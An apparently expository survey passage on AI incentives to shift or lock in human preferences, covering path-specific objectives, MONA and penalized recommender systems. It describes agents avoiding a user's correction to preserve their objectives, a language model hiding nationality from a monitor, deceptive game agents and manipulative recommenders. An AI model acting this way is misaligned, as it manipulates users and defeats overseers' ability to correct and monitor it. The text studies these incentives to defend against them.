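If preferences drive behavior, an agent can also gain by preventing them from changing. Suppose Alice's assistant scores the next ten days by her present wishes. A healthy day scores +1 and a fast-food day −1. There is an even chance that her taste changes at once, in which case she orders fast food herself every day. The assistant can do nothing, or it can spend one day, which scores 0, making sure that her present taste lasts. (All the figures are invented.)

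If the assistant does nothing, the expected total is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

If the assistant secures Alice's taste, it scores 0 on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9. Its best policy is therefore to influence what she wants, even though her future preferences are not part of its score.

Both definitions of an incentive apply. Her taste has a one-half chance of changing, and securing it reduces that chance to zero, so the best policy alters how her preferences would naturally evolve. To test for an instrumental control incentive, suppose the assistant spends the day securing her taste, but her taste then responds as if the assistant had done nothing. The expected total drops from 9 to 0, so the whole gain comes from the assistant's effect on her preferences.

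The result holds even if the chance that her taste changes is well below one half. If that chance is p and the horizon is H days, doing nothing earns H(1 − 2p) on average and securing her taste earns H − 1. Securing it is better whenever p is greater than 1/(2H). With ten days, a chance above 5% is enough. With a year of dinners, the threshold is about 0.14%, so the assistant would spend a day guarding against even a very unlikely change. A longer horizon strengthens the incentive to preserve preferences here, just as it strengthened the incentive to convert Bob under real-time reward.

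Real-time reward could have avoided this incentive. Suppose that Alice would score a fast-food day +1 after her taste changed. The assistant would expect 10 from doing nothing, whether or not her taste changed, and only 9 from securing her taste, so it would leave her alone. But if she would score fast food +2 after the change, the assistant would gain from the change and might try to cause it. Rewarding the assistant by her present preferences removes that reason to change her but gives it a reason to keep her the same.

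Alice did ask for help in staying healthy, and the assistant might secure her taste harmlessly, by cooking her something delicious. It might also frighten her about heart disease or keep her away from friends who eat burgers. These methods all count the same in the calculation if they take one day and work equally well. But Alice asked the assistant to refuse her later requests, which would affect her dinners and not her taste. If a refusal were enough, the assistant would earn 10 and have no reason to go further. It gains from working on her taste because she can order without the assistant.

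Carroll and colleagues describe the same incentive in their version of *Overcooked*, where the human comes to like whatever they do. Suppose the human initially cares only about the score and delivering plates. While on the far side of the kitchen, they could bring back an onion with almost no extra effort. This would help with the dish, but it would also make them like carrying onions, and they would then deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximizes initial reward therefore has a reason to block them from picking up the onion or putting it in the pot, which would keep them from finding out that they might have enjoyed it.

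### Agents that plan for a new objective

In the dinner example, Alice's later taste matters because it affects what she does. It can also affect what the assistant does, if the assistant updates its objective as her taste changes. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimization may follow one plan today and undo it tomorrow under a new reward function, which makes it *time-inconsistent*. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that account for this inconsistency when they plan from agents that ignore it.

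A small grid illustrates the difference. In it, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

- An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
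- An agent that optimizes its current reward function and plans for later changes leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user, because a correction would lead it to stop collecting rocks.
- An agent that optimizes its current reward function and ignores later changes neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user. It plans as if it would go on collecting rocks forever, and if it happens to meet the user, it switches to diamonds.

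The agent that plans ahead behaves as the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) predicted. He argued that agents will want to preserve their objectives so that their future actions serve their present goals. The agent that ignores changes does not try to preserve its objectives, because it is systematically wrong about its own future. Everitt and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning methods may already differ in this way. Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that evaluates actions by what the agent will actually do next, may account for them.

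The same distinction applies to Alice's dinners. Suppose first that she orders her own food, as before. Then suppose that she leaves all the ordering to the assistant, which always orders what she currently prefers. The assistant's expected totals, by her present wishes, are as follows:

| How the assistant plans | Who orders | Doing nothing | Securing her taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for changes in its objective | Alice | 0 | 9 |
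| Allows for changes in its objective | Assistant | 0 | 9 |
| Ignores changes in its objective | Alice | 0 | 9 |
| Ignores changes in its objective | Assistant | 10 | 9 |

The assistant leaves her taste alone only in the last case. It expects to order healthy food for ten days, so it sees nothing to guard against. Half the time it is wrong and ends up ordering fast food, so its actual average, judged by her present wishes, is 0. The assistant is safe to correct because it makes this error. When Alice orders for herself, however, it makes no difference that the assistant ignores changes in its own objective, because she is the one ordering the fast food.

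Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which ignores later changes to its reward function has no instrumental goal to influence that function, provided that it is *private* and *state-based*. A private reward function can affect the world only through the agent's actions. A file on a computer may meet this condition, but a person's preferences don't, because people act on them. So the guarantee can apply to the assistant's record of Alice's preferences, but not to the preferences themselves.

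"State-based" means that the reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force when the agent reaches it. Current preferences can also break this condition. If Alice now wants to enjoy her future dinners, whatever her taste is by then, an agent that serves her current preferences still gains by making her easier to please.

### Re-learning preferences at each step

An agent that re-learns what the person wants at every step avoids the crudest form of lock-in. If the converted Bob recovers by chance, the system learns that he now objects to conspiracy content and stops showing it. If Derek comes to hate being a poet, the assistant stops encouraging him. Evidence from current systems also favors updating. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a research review, recommends that agents keep tracking their users' preferences. It cites a study in which the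 preferences people stated at the start of a session often differed from their behavior and drifted over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which keeping the reward model fixed while preferences shifted led to problems such as *reward hacking*, where an agent scores well without doing what its designers intended.

But re-learning doesn't help Bob while he stays converted. Each time the system asks, he says he wants more conspiracy content, so it shows him more, and he is still converted the next time it asks. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that periodically retraining a reward model may not be enough to undo lock-in.

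Combining re-learning with natural-shifts reward can even produce lock-in that a single plan would have avoided. If converted Bob were left alone, he would still be converted at the present step but would return to his original outlook from the next step on. The best ten-step plan is therefore to show him conspiracy content once, for a reward of 100, and then stop, for a reward of 10 at each of the other nine steps. The total is 190, compared with −10 for stopping immediately. But the showing keeps him converted, so each time the system plans again, it faces the same choice and postpones stopping by another step, and therefore never stops.

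Derek's assistant still encourages him at first, because he wants it to at the time. When he comes to hate the life, it lets him leave. If his old ambition then returns, it encourages him again. Re-learning his preferences shortens each period of unhappiness but doesn't prevent another.

Serving current preferences also leaves open which of them the agent should learn. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people hold several kinds of preference at once, from passing urges to long-term commitments, and that these can conflict. People often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are distant, then take the earlier one once it is available. Each morning Alice may want salad for dinner, and each evening she may want a burger, without any lasting change in her values. An assistant that re-learns her wishes at dinner time gives her the burger every night. An assistant that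 follows her morning wishes keeps to her plan, but it will also hold her to that plan if she has really changed her mind.

Finally, re-learning doesn't make an agent prepare for what it will learn. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that cares only about its current objective may leave itself unable to achieve the next one. An assistant might spend Alice's whole food budget on a nonrefundable year of salads, for example, and discover a week later that she wants something else. They think an agent does better here if it learns its objective through a process it can't influence, because an agent uncertain about its objective can prepare for several possible ones. But such an agent may dismiss a genuine update as uninformative if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express what they want. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns through a process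 it can't influence but plans as if no one will change that process. It then has no reason to resist if the user replaces the process with one that simply adopts the latest instructions.

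## Objectives that ignore gains made through changed preferences

An assistant that scores Alice's dinners by her present wishes can still gain by changing her taste, because her taste affects what she orders and what she orders affects the score. Choosing different preferences for the reward function doesn't prevent this. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose an objective that does. When the agent compares its options, it ignores every gain or loss caused by a change in preferences, whether the change affects the reward directly or through what the person does.

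### Delicate state

The proposal divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a *delicate* part, Z. A part of the state is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs, for example, are delicate.

Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons a state can be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. A reward may be unenforceable, because if Z is the program that computes the reward, an altered program might no longer penalize the alteration. The law may forbid a reward, as it might for a trading agent that profits by moving a market price. Designers may also want to divide roles, as judges do when they apply the law without regard to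 its political consequences. Preferences are subtle mainly for the first two reasons. Leaving them out of the reward is not enough to protect them, because they interact with the robust state, as Alice's taste does with her dinners.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a state makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed correctly in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Their method suits such states, which resist accidents but not deliberate attacks. In their example from computer security, making users type "Delete my repo" before deleting their work prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, while a secret password helps against both.

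Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. One example can prove that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable.

### What the objective counts

The method relies on the *path-specific effect*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. An ordinary causal effect compares the outcome of an action a with the outcome of a default action ā. A path-specific effect makes the same comparison but includes only the influence that passes along chosen arrows of the causal diagram. It treats the other arrows as if the agent had taken ā.

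A *path-specific objective* tells the agent to maximize the effect on its total utility U along arrows that do not carry its influence into Z. Write Z_ā for the course the delicate state would take under the default action. The effect is then

U_{a, Z_ā} − U_ā.

The first term is the utility if the agent takes action a but the delicate state develops as it would have under ā. The second term is the same for every a, so the agent can maximize the first alone. The first term is the kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, but here it is the agent's objective. Because the agent will act again later, the designer must also assume a policy for its future actions.

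The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action.
2. Predict how the person's preferences would develop under it.
3. For each possible action, predict the rest of the world and the rewards with those preferences in place of the actual ones.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

Suppose that Alice's taste has a 20% chance of changing at once, and that her assistant can again spend one day, which scores 0, making sure it lasts. A healthy day scores +1 and a fast-food day −1. Over ten days, doing nothing scores 6 on average and securing her taste scores 9, so an assistant that scores outcomes by her present wishes will secure it. If the assistant instead uses a path-specific objective with "do nothing" as the default, it computes scores as if her taste had a 20% chance of changing whatever it does. Doing nothing still scores 6, but securing her taste uses up a day without any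 benefit and scores 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so the assistant leaves her taste alone.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the objective removes the instrumental control incentive on Z in general. They delete the diagram's arrows into future delicate states from the agent's present and later actions, and from the robust states those actions can affect. This leaves no path of arrows from the present action to any future Z, so by the graphical test the altered diagram allows no such incentive.

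In the altered model, every variable that depends on Z receives Z_ā instead, so an action's ordinary utility there equals its path-specific score in the original model, apart from the constant. An agent that maximizes the path-specific score in the real world therefore behaves like an ordinary agent in the altered model and has the same incentives, which makes the altered diagram the right one for judging it.

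### Choosing a baseline

The designer has to decide which preferences to put in place of the actual ones. Farquhar and colleagues describe three baselines:

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those predicted under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | Those predicted by a rule that the designer writes | Knowledge of how preferences usually develop |
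| Fixed state | Those the person has at the start | A record of them, and little natural change |

The policy baseline is the most principled, and the fixed and state baselines are approximations for designers who cannot simulate the whole system. If a teenager's taste in music will change within two years, a system with a fixed baseline still plans both years around today's taste. A state baseline allows for the change, but its accuracy depends on the designer's guess about how the taste will change. A policy baseline requires a trustworthy default, which is a problem for a video feed because no option amounts to doing nothing.

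All three remove the incentive as long as the substituted preferences do not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is evaluating. These preferences also must not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the usual guarantees that training converges would then no longer apply.

A policy baseline resembles the natural-shifts reward of Carroll and colleagues, which also uses the preferences a person would have had if the agent had done nothing. But natural-shifts reward applies those preferences to what actually happens. Charlie, for example, always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. Under natural-shifts reward, the agent still gains by making him anxious about dehydration, because he then drinks more. A path-specific objective calculates the score as if he still aimed for two units and drank one, so his anxiety adds nothing.

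### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route runs beside a river, and a person is standing on it. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
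| Push the person | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed baseline evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption the short way is always blocked, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

In such a simple world, designers could get the same result with a penalty. A penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce the value of the ordinary agent's plan to −1. Farquhar and colleagues use that penalty only to judge the agents, because the method is meant for states that nobody knows how to write a penalty for.

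Farquhar and colleagues then give the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally pushes the person by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes that as the new starting point, and the short way is worth 10. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for pushes. They think this flexibility is often desirable. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would score lower, even with the penalty included.

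Whether this behavior is acceptable depends partly on what the accident changed. If a random recommendation gives a viewer a taste for cycling, showing more cycling videos serves the viewer's current preferences. But if it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a system that used his new preferences as its baseline would entrench them. The agent's reward also gives it no incentive to help the person in the river get out.

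How often accidents happen and who benefits from them also matter. The agent has no reason to cause accidents deliberately, because its own objective gives the careful and clumsy versions the same score of 1. But the clumsy version earns more actual reward, 1.43 compared with 1, so a developer or population-based training selecting on actual reward would keep it. Exploiting accidents is therefore tolerable if they are rare, nobody selects agents for having them, and serving the changed person does not make the change last.

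### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. At each step, the simulation draws a user, and users of more loyal types appear more often. The recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks according to their interests. Users' loyalty rises or falls with their interest in the top article, but their interest in its topic always rises. Krueger and colleagues based this last rule on the *illusory truth effect*, in which seeing a false story once makes people more likely to believe it later.

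The rules of this simulation therefore make users' interests drift, and population-based training increased the drift. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with selection every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user typically came to dominate the audience. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the gain.

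The 2022 version had 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a site may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which recommenders survive selection. The fixed baseline kept interests as they were at the start. The policy baseline used the interests users would have developed under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's favorite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

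All three baselines reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same as without the method, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as the researchers intended.

Users' interests still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Their interests drift faster when they see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often. A recommender with no incentive to change its users can therefore change them more as it becomes more accurate. In the theory's terms, these users' interests are not stable.

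Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, rotating learners between copies of the environment, which they call *context swapping*. It worked well in their two unit tests but not in the recommender. In the 2022 experiments, context swapping slowed learning at first, and users' interests drifted less. But it also kept the recommenders from overfitting, which eventually made them more accurate, and by the end it caused more drift.

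Farquhar and colleagues explain the failure by comparing context swapping with a policy baseline. The other copies of the environment stand in for what would have happened without the learner's influence. But each learner returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also diverge over time, while a proper baseline restarts from the current state at each decision.

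The treatment of loyalty is open to question, because loyalty in the simulation is a user's tendency to come back to the site, and a growing wish to come back could itself be a preference shift. A real recommender with this objective would still gain by making users want to visit more often, whether through good service or by encouraging a habit they would rather not have.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

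Researchers had proposed several methods of this kind before 2022. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized an idea of Chris Olah's. Let A be the agent's action, B the variable whose influence it should ignore, and C the outcome. If d is the probability distribution from which the agent actually draws its actions, then any distribution d′ has the score

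v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

Here B depends on an action drawn from d, while the outcome depends on a separate action drawn from d′. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d.

This definition is circular because its default is the agent's own behavior. In Taylor's example, an agent can make ten paperclips, which leads someone to press its shutdown button, or it can shut down immediately. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets a point for each paperclip. If someone does, it gets 10 points for having shut down and nothing for paperclips. An agent that plans to make paperclips takes the button press as given, so it would score higher by shutting down. If it plans to shut down, it takes the unpressed button as given, so it would score higher by making paperclips. Two further options, pressing the button itself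 or destroying it, do not help. The only consistent policy is to choose between paperclips and shutdown with equal probability. The agent calculates that this policy is worth 5 points, but it actually earns 0 whichever option it chooses. A baseline that does not depend on the agent's current policy avoids the circularity.

A commenter on Taylor's post described another drawback. Suppose that someone will press the button only if a coin has landed heads, and that the agent sees the coin before it acts. The agent's formula samples the button press independently of what the agent has seen, so the agent ignores the coin. One participant thought this was exactly the behavior the objective specified. The commenter wanted an agent that would respond to signs of a coming change without trying to cause or prevent it. The policy and state baselines of 2022 allow this, because they predict Z from the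 present state. For example, a recommender that knows a user has just joined a chess club could plan for a growing interest in chess.

*Decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the agent feedback on an action other than the one it took. If taking some action distorts the feedback, the distortion then affects the rating of a different action, so the agent does not learn to favor the action that caused it. This method guards against corrupted feedback, not against preference shifts, but it has the same structure. Farquhar and colleagues place it and several other proposals in their framework as follows:

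| Proposal | Delicate state | What replaces its actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The process that generates rewards | The result of another action drawn from the same policy |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | The one that a default policy would have led to |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | Those the user had at the start |
| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function | The present one |
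| Context swapping | The whole environment | A copy in which another learner has acted |

The grid-world agent used a counterfactual reward when it adopted whatever career the mother would have recommended if the agent had gone straight to her. Researchers working on counterfactual reward have often assumed that the delicate state cannot directly affect the rest of the world. That may be true of a reward program, but people act on their preferences, so human preferences require the more general framework. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that all these proposals are safe only if the delicate state is stable, which the earlier papers had not acknowledged.

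### What the designer has to know

When effects extend over several steps, experiments alone cannot measure a path-specific effect. Suppose the first posts a user sees lead them to join a forum. Membership affects their later clicks both directly and by changing their tastes, but the objective counts only the direct effect. To score those first posts, the designer needs to know how often the user would click if they had joined the forum but their tastes had developed as if they had not. No experiment can put the same user in both conditions.

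A designer with a simulator can calculate the effect by running the simulation under both conditions and combining the results, given some further assumptions about its random inputs. Farquhar and colleagues add that milder assumptions might be enough to bound the effect. Their approximations remove the incentive even when inaccurate, because the substituted preferences still do not depend on the agent's action. But an agent that maximizes an inaccurate score may choose badly.

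The manipulation can also return if the score is inaccurate. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game in which losing to a mace changes a player's skill and opinion together, so the system may learn to predict purchases from skill alone.

The method works in a version of the game where a flashy sword replaces the mace. Players learn the same skill whichever of the two swords their opponent uses, so only a change of opinion can explain why some of them then buy the expensive one. The method fails in the mace version because a player's skill carries information about their opinion, which Armstrong and Gorman call *mutual information*. They argue that this will be common because manipulation usually leaves traces in other variables. Those traces also predict purchases, so a predictor that relies on them will tend to favor the same manipulative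 actions as before.

The 2022 paper treats this objection as a problem of stability. If the delicate state shares information with the utility, the agent may systematically influence that state even without an incentive to. This answers only part of the objection, because stability is a property of the person and the error in the mace game is in the predictor. Even if players' opinions withstood every ordinary accident, a system that had learned the wrong predictor would still choose opponents who distort those opinions.

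A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post suggested also holding the player's skill fixed. The designer could hold fixed every other variable that reflects the manipulation, but each one added would make the system less able to increase purchases by any means. The commenter said that choosing opponents at random would be easier in practice.

Designers also have to decide which variables exist and which are delicate, and they have to observe those variables at least in part. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision and note that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe. The list of delicate variables could be long. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal gains from making people less inclined to override it, even if its goal is their welfare. If so, the list would also have to include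 people's willingness to override the agent.

### Ignoring everything after the next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a related method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), that does not require a list of delicate variables. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Training maximizes the sum for that step alone. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but it learns this from the overseer rather than from experience of what later earned a reward.

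The paper uses the same graphical test to prove that an agent trained this way has a control incentive on the present state and rewards but not on any later ones. It describes the recommender with a frozen preference model as a special case in which the environment gives no reward. By this argument, a chatbot trained with the method would gain nothing by making its user easier to please in later turns. The method also discards any legitimate gain that the overseer doesn't foresee, so it may reduce performance.

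In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text whether to accept them. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording in a way a monitor did not detect. The model did not learn to do this under the new method.

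The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgment with an automatic one. A frozen model made the decision from the rewritten text, and its result served as the approval. *MONA* describes this scheme as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The approval now depended on the consequences of the action, and the hidden signals returned. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone. A baseline for preferences would fail in the same way if it predicted a user's tastes by simulating their reaction to the post that the agent was evaluating.

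The method also does not help with influence that takes effect within a single step, such as flattery, as *MONA* acknowledges. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

### Help that disappears and influence that remains

A path-specific objective discards good influence along with bad. Diana's AI trainer, for example, would evaluate every nudge as if she stayed tired, so it would leave her on the couch. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports the same difficulty in two small games about deception, which changes beliefs rather than preferences.

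In the first game, a player who is strong nine times in ten chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who cannot see the player's strength decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent always defends, which deceives the opponent whenever the agent is weak. An agent trained to ignore its influence on the opponent's decision defends when it is strong and retreats when it is weak.

In the second game, the agent knows a number that its partner has to guess, and it earns points only through the partner's guess. Occasionally it can earn more by misleading the partner. An agent that ignored its influence on the guess had no other way to earn points, so it learned nothing. A tutor would have a similar problem if its designers treated everything in the student's mind as delicate.

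Sahbane and colleagues got better results in the second game with *shielding*, in which a monitor checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails. The agent learned to report the number honestly. But shielding requires a definition of the forbidden influence and a safe starting policy. Their monitor also checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a larger world. Shielding is not an easy substitute for path-specific objectives, because designers often turn to those when they cannot define which preference changes are bad.

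Under a path-specific objective, harmful influence can continue as a side effect, as it did when the rousing post drew more clicks immediately. Ward, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that the method does not prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers and filter bubbles. They suggest combining it with other techniques, but a penalty on preference change would bring back some of the incentives that the path-specific objective removes.

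## Predicting and penalizing preference shifts in recommender systems

To penalize a recommender for changing its users' preferences, a designer has to estimate those preferences, predict how they would shift under that recommender, and decide which shifts to allow. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do all three using only records that a platform already keeps. They want designers to apply it before deployment, because the choice of recommender affects how users' preferences will change.

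### Inferring preferences from choices

A platform knows which items it offered and which one the user picked, but not what the user wanted. The paper represents the user's preferences at step t by a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item by a list x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the product x·uₜ, which is high when the item has the features the user likes. At each step the recommender offers a *slate*, a selection of items, and the user picks one according to the rule

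P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β x·uₜ).

The number β measures how consistently the user picks what they value. At β = 0 they pick at random from the slate, and at a high β they almost always pick the item they value most. Economists call this kind of rule a *conditional logit* model. The method assumes that the designer knows the rule, including β, but not how preferences change.

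A neural network learns the rest from past interactions. It takes the slates and picks so far and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, which is a probability for each possible uₜ₊₁. The choice rule turns that belief into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network to make these predictions match the actual picks. The training data doesn't include the user's true preferences, so the network learns to output whatever preferences would best explain the picks if the choice rule were correct.

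### Predicting the effect of a new recommender

Once trained, the network can stand in for users who meet a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. The network reads the user's history and outputs a belief about their preferences.
2. The new recommender produces a slate.
3. The program draws a simulated pick, using the belief and the choice rule.
4. The slate and the pick join the history.

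Averaging over many runs gives the predicted preferences at each future step, for one user or for a whole population.

A penalty also requires estimating what the user would want by now if they had used a different recommender from the start, which is harder. One network infers the user's starting preferences from their later choices, and another uses those to predict how their preferences would have changed under the other recommender. In the paper's tests, these estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than ordinary predictions.

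### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues name a few ways preferences can develop that they more or less trust, which they call *safe shifts*. They treat a large departure from these as a reason to investigate, without trying to define a bad preference shift. This approach is deliberately cautious and will also flag harmless changes.

The researchers use two references. One is the user's initial preferences, which they describe as a very crude choice because it treats every change as suspect. The other is natural preference evolution, which would ideally be how preferences develop when users can see and absorb all available content and fully control their own development. No such users exist, so the researchers substitute the preferences people would develop under random recommendations.

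The distance between the predicted shift and a safe one is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item the user picks under the recommender on trial. It compares how much users value what they consume with how much they would have valued the same items under the safe preferences. If a feed has taught Bob to enjoy conspiracy content that the original Bob would have hated, D is large.

D can be zero even when preferences have moved, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and the value of an item is the cosine of the angle between them. A user moves from 130° to 170° and picks items at 150°. Those items are 20° from both the old and new preferences, so D is zero despite a shift of 40°. D can also be negative, if the user picks items that their earlier self would have liked more than they do now. D detects people coming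 to like what they would otherwise have disliked. This is closer to the worry about manipulation than movement alone is, but it misses some shifts. The researchers note that a designer could easily substitute another measure.

### What the penalized recommender maximizes

The penalized objective subtracts both distances from total engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂:

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(random).

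Each distance contains the engagement term, so the expression rearranges to

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] + ν₁ Σₜ E[xₜ·u₀] + ν₂ Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ],

where uₜʳⁿᵈ stands for the preferences under random recommendations. In the experiments all three sums have equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

The first of these three sums is real-time reward, the second is initial reward, and the third is natural-shifts reward with a random feed in place of "do nothing". The penalized recommender therefore maximizes a blend of objectives that each have known faults. Carroll and colleagues describe the blend as hedging their bets about the value of a preference shift, while making explicit that the value should not be zero.

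### A simulation in which manipulation pays

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because the test requires knowing users' true preferences. Preferences and items are represented as directions on a circle, and the items are spread evenly around it, so no preference is easier to serve than another. Users' preferences start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

Users with some tastes are more predictable than others, and β has local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. When a slate is evenly mixed, the items a user picks are worth about 0.45 to them on average at 80° and about 0.86 at 270°, where a perfect match is worth 1. Moving a user from 80° to 270° would therefore nearly double engagement without improving the feed.

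The feed can also influence the simulated users' preferences. At each step, users adopt new preferences at random, favoring those that would make the coming feed more enjoyable but still giving most of the weight to their current preferences. They expect future slates to resemble the current one, with its most common items even more common, so a feed full of one kind of content gives them a reason to start liking that content. The researchers adapted this behavior from Bernheim and colleagues' (2021) economic theory of chosen preferences.

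Under random recommendations, preferences stayed fairly diffuse and drifted mostly towards the nearer region, at 80°. Reinforcement learning with a long horizon drove users to the far region, at 270°. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The table gives total engagement by three standards, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

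| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning is the best of the four by the usual measure. But its users ended up consuming things that, on balance, they would have been indifferent to under their initial preferences and would have slightly disliked under the preferences they would have had after a random feed. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both sets of preferences.

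The penalized recommender was trained to maximize this sum, so its score of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. A high score shows that training worked, but not that the sum measures what matters. The simulated preferences, which no longer gathered at 270°, are better evidence.

Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which leaves the recommender below even the unpenalized myopic one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would probably notice it. The penalized myopic recommender gained engagement compared with its unpenalized version, but the researchers regard its behavior as somewhat arbitrary because it optimizes the penalized objective one step at a time and cannot plan for where users' preferences will end up.

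They also acknowledge that they designed the setting so that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. The setting therefore cannot show how much a recommender would gain from manipulation on a real platform, and neither can the political simulation of Kasirzadeh and Evans.

### When the designer has only a learned model

A real platform would have to train and score its recommenders on a model of its users. A repeat of the experiment therefore used networks trained on simulated records. The data consisted of 10,000 interaction sequences of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and the rest held out for checking. On the held-out sequences, the network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true dynamics.

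They then trained recommenders on either the simulated users or the learned model, and computed the summed score in two ways:

| Trained on | Penalty | True sum | Sum estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | no | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users | yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | no | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

A penalized recommender trained only on the learned model reached a true sum of 15.52 and did nearly as well as one trained on the users themselves. The estimates also ranked each penalized recommender above its unpenalized counterpart, so a designer relying on them would have chosen correctly.

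The learned model's estimates are least accurate for the unpenalized recommenders, where a designer most needs accuracy. They are too high by 2.6 and 3.8, while the estimates for penalized recommenders are off by about 1 or less. These errors made the manipulative recommenders look much safer than they were. The model also missed most of the engagement they gained. Among the recommenders trained on the simulated users, the unpenalized one gained 2.21 more engagement than the penalized one, but the model estimated a difference of only 0.16.

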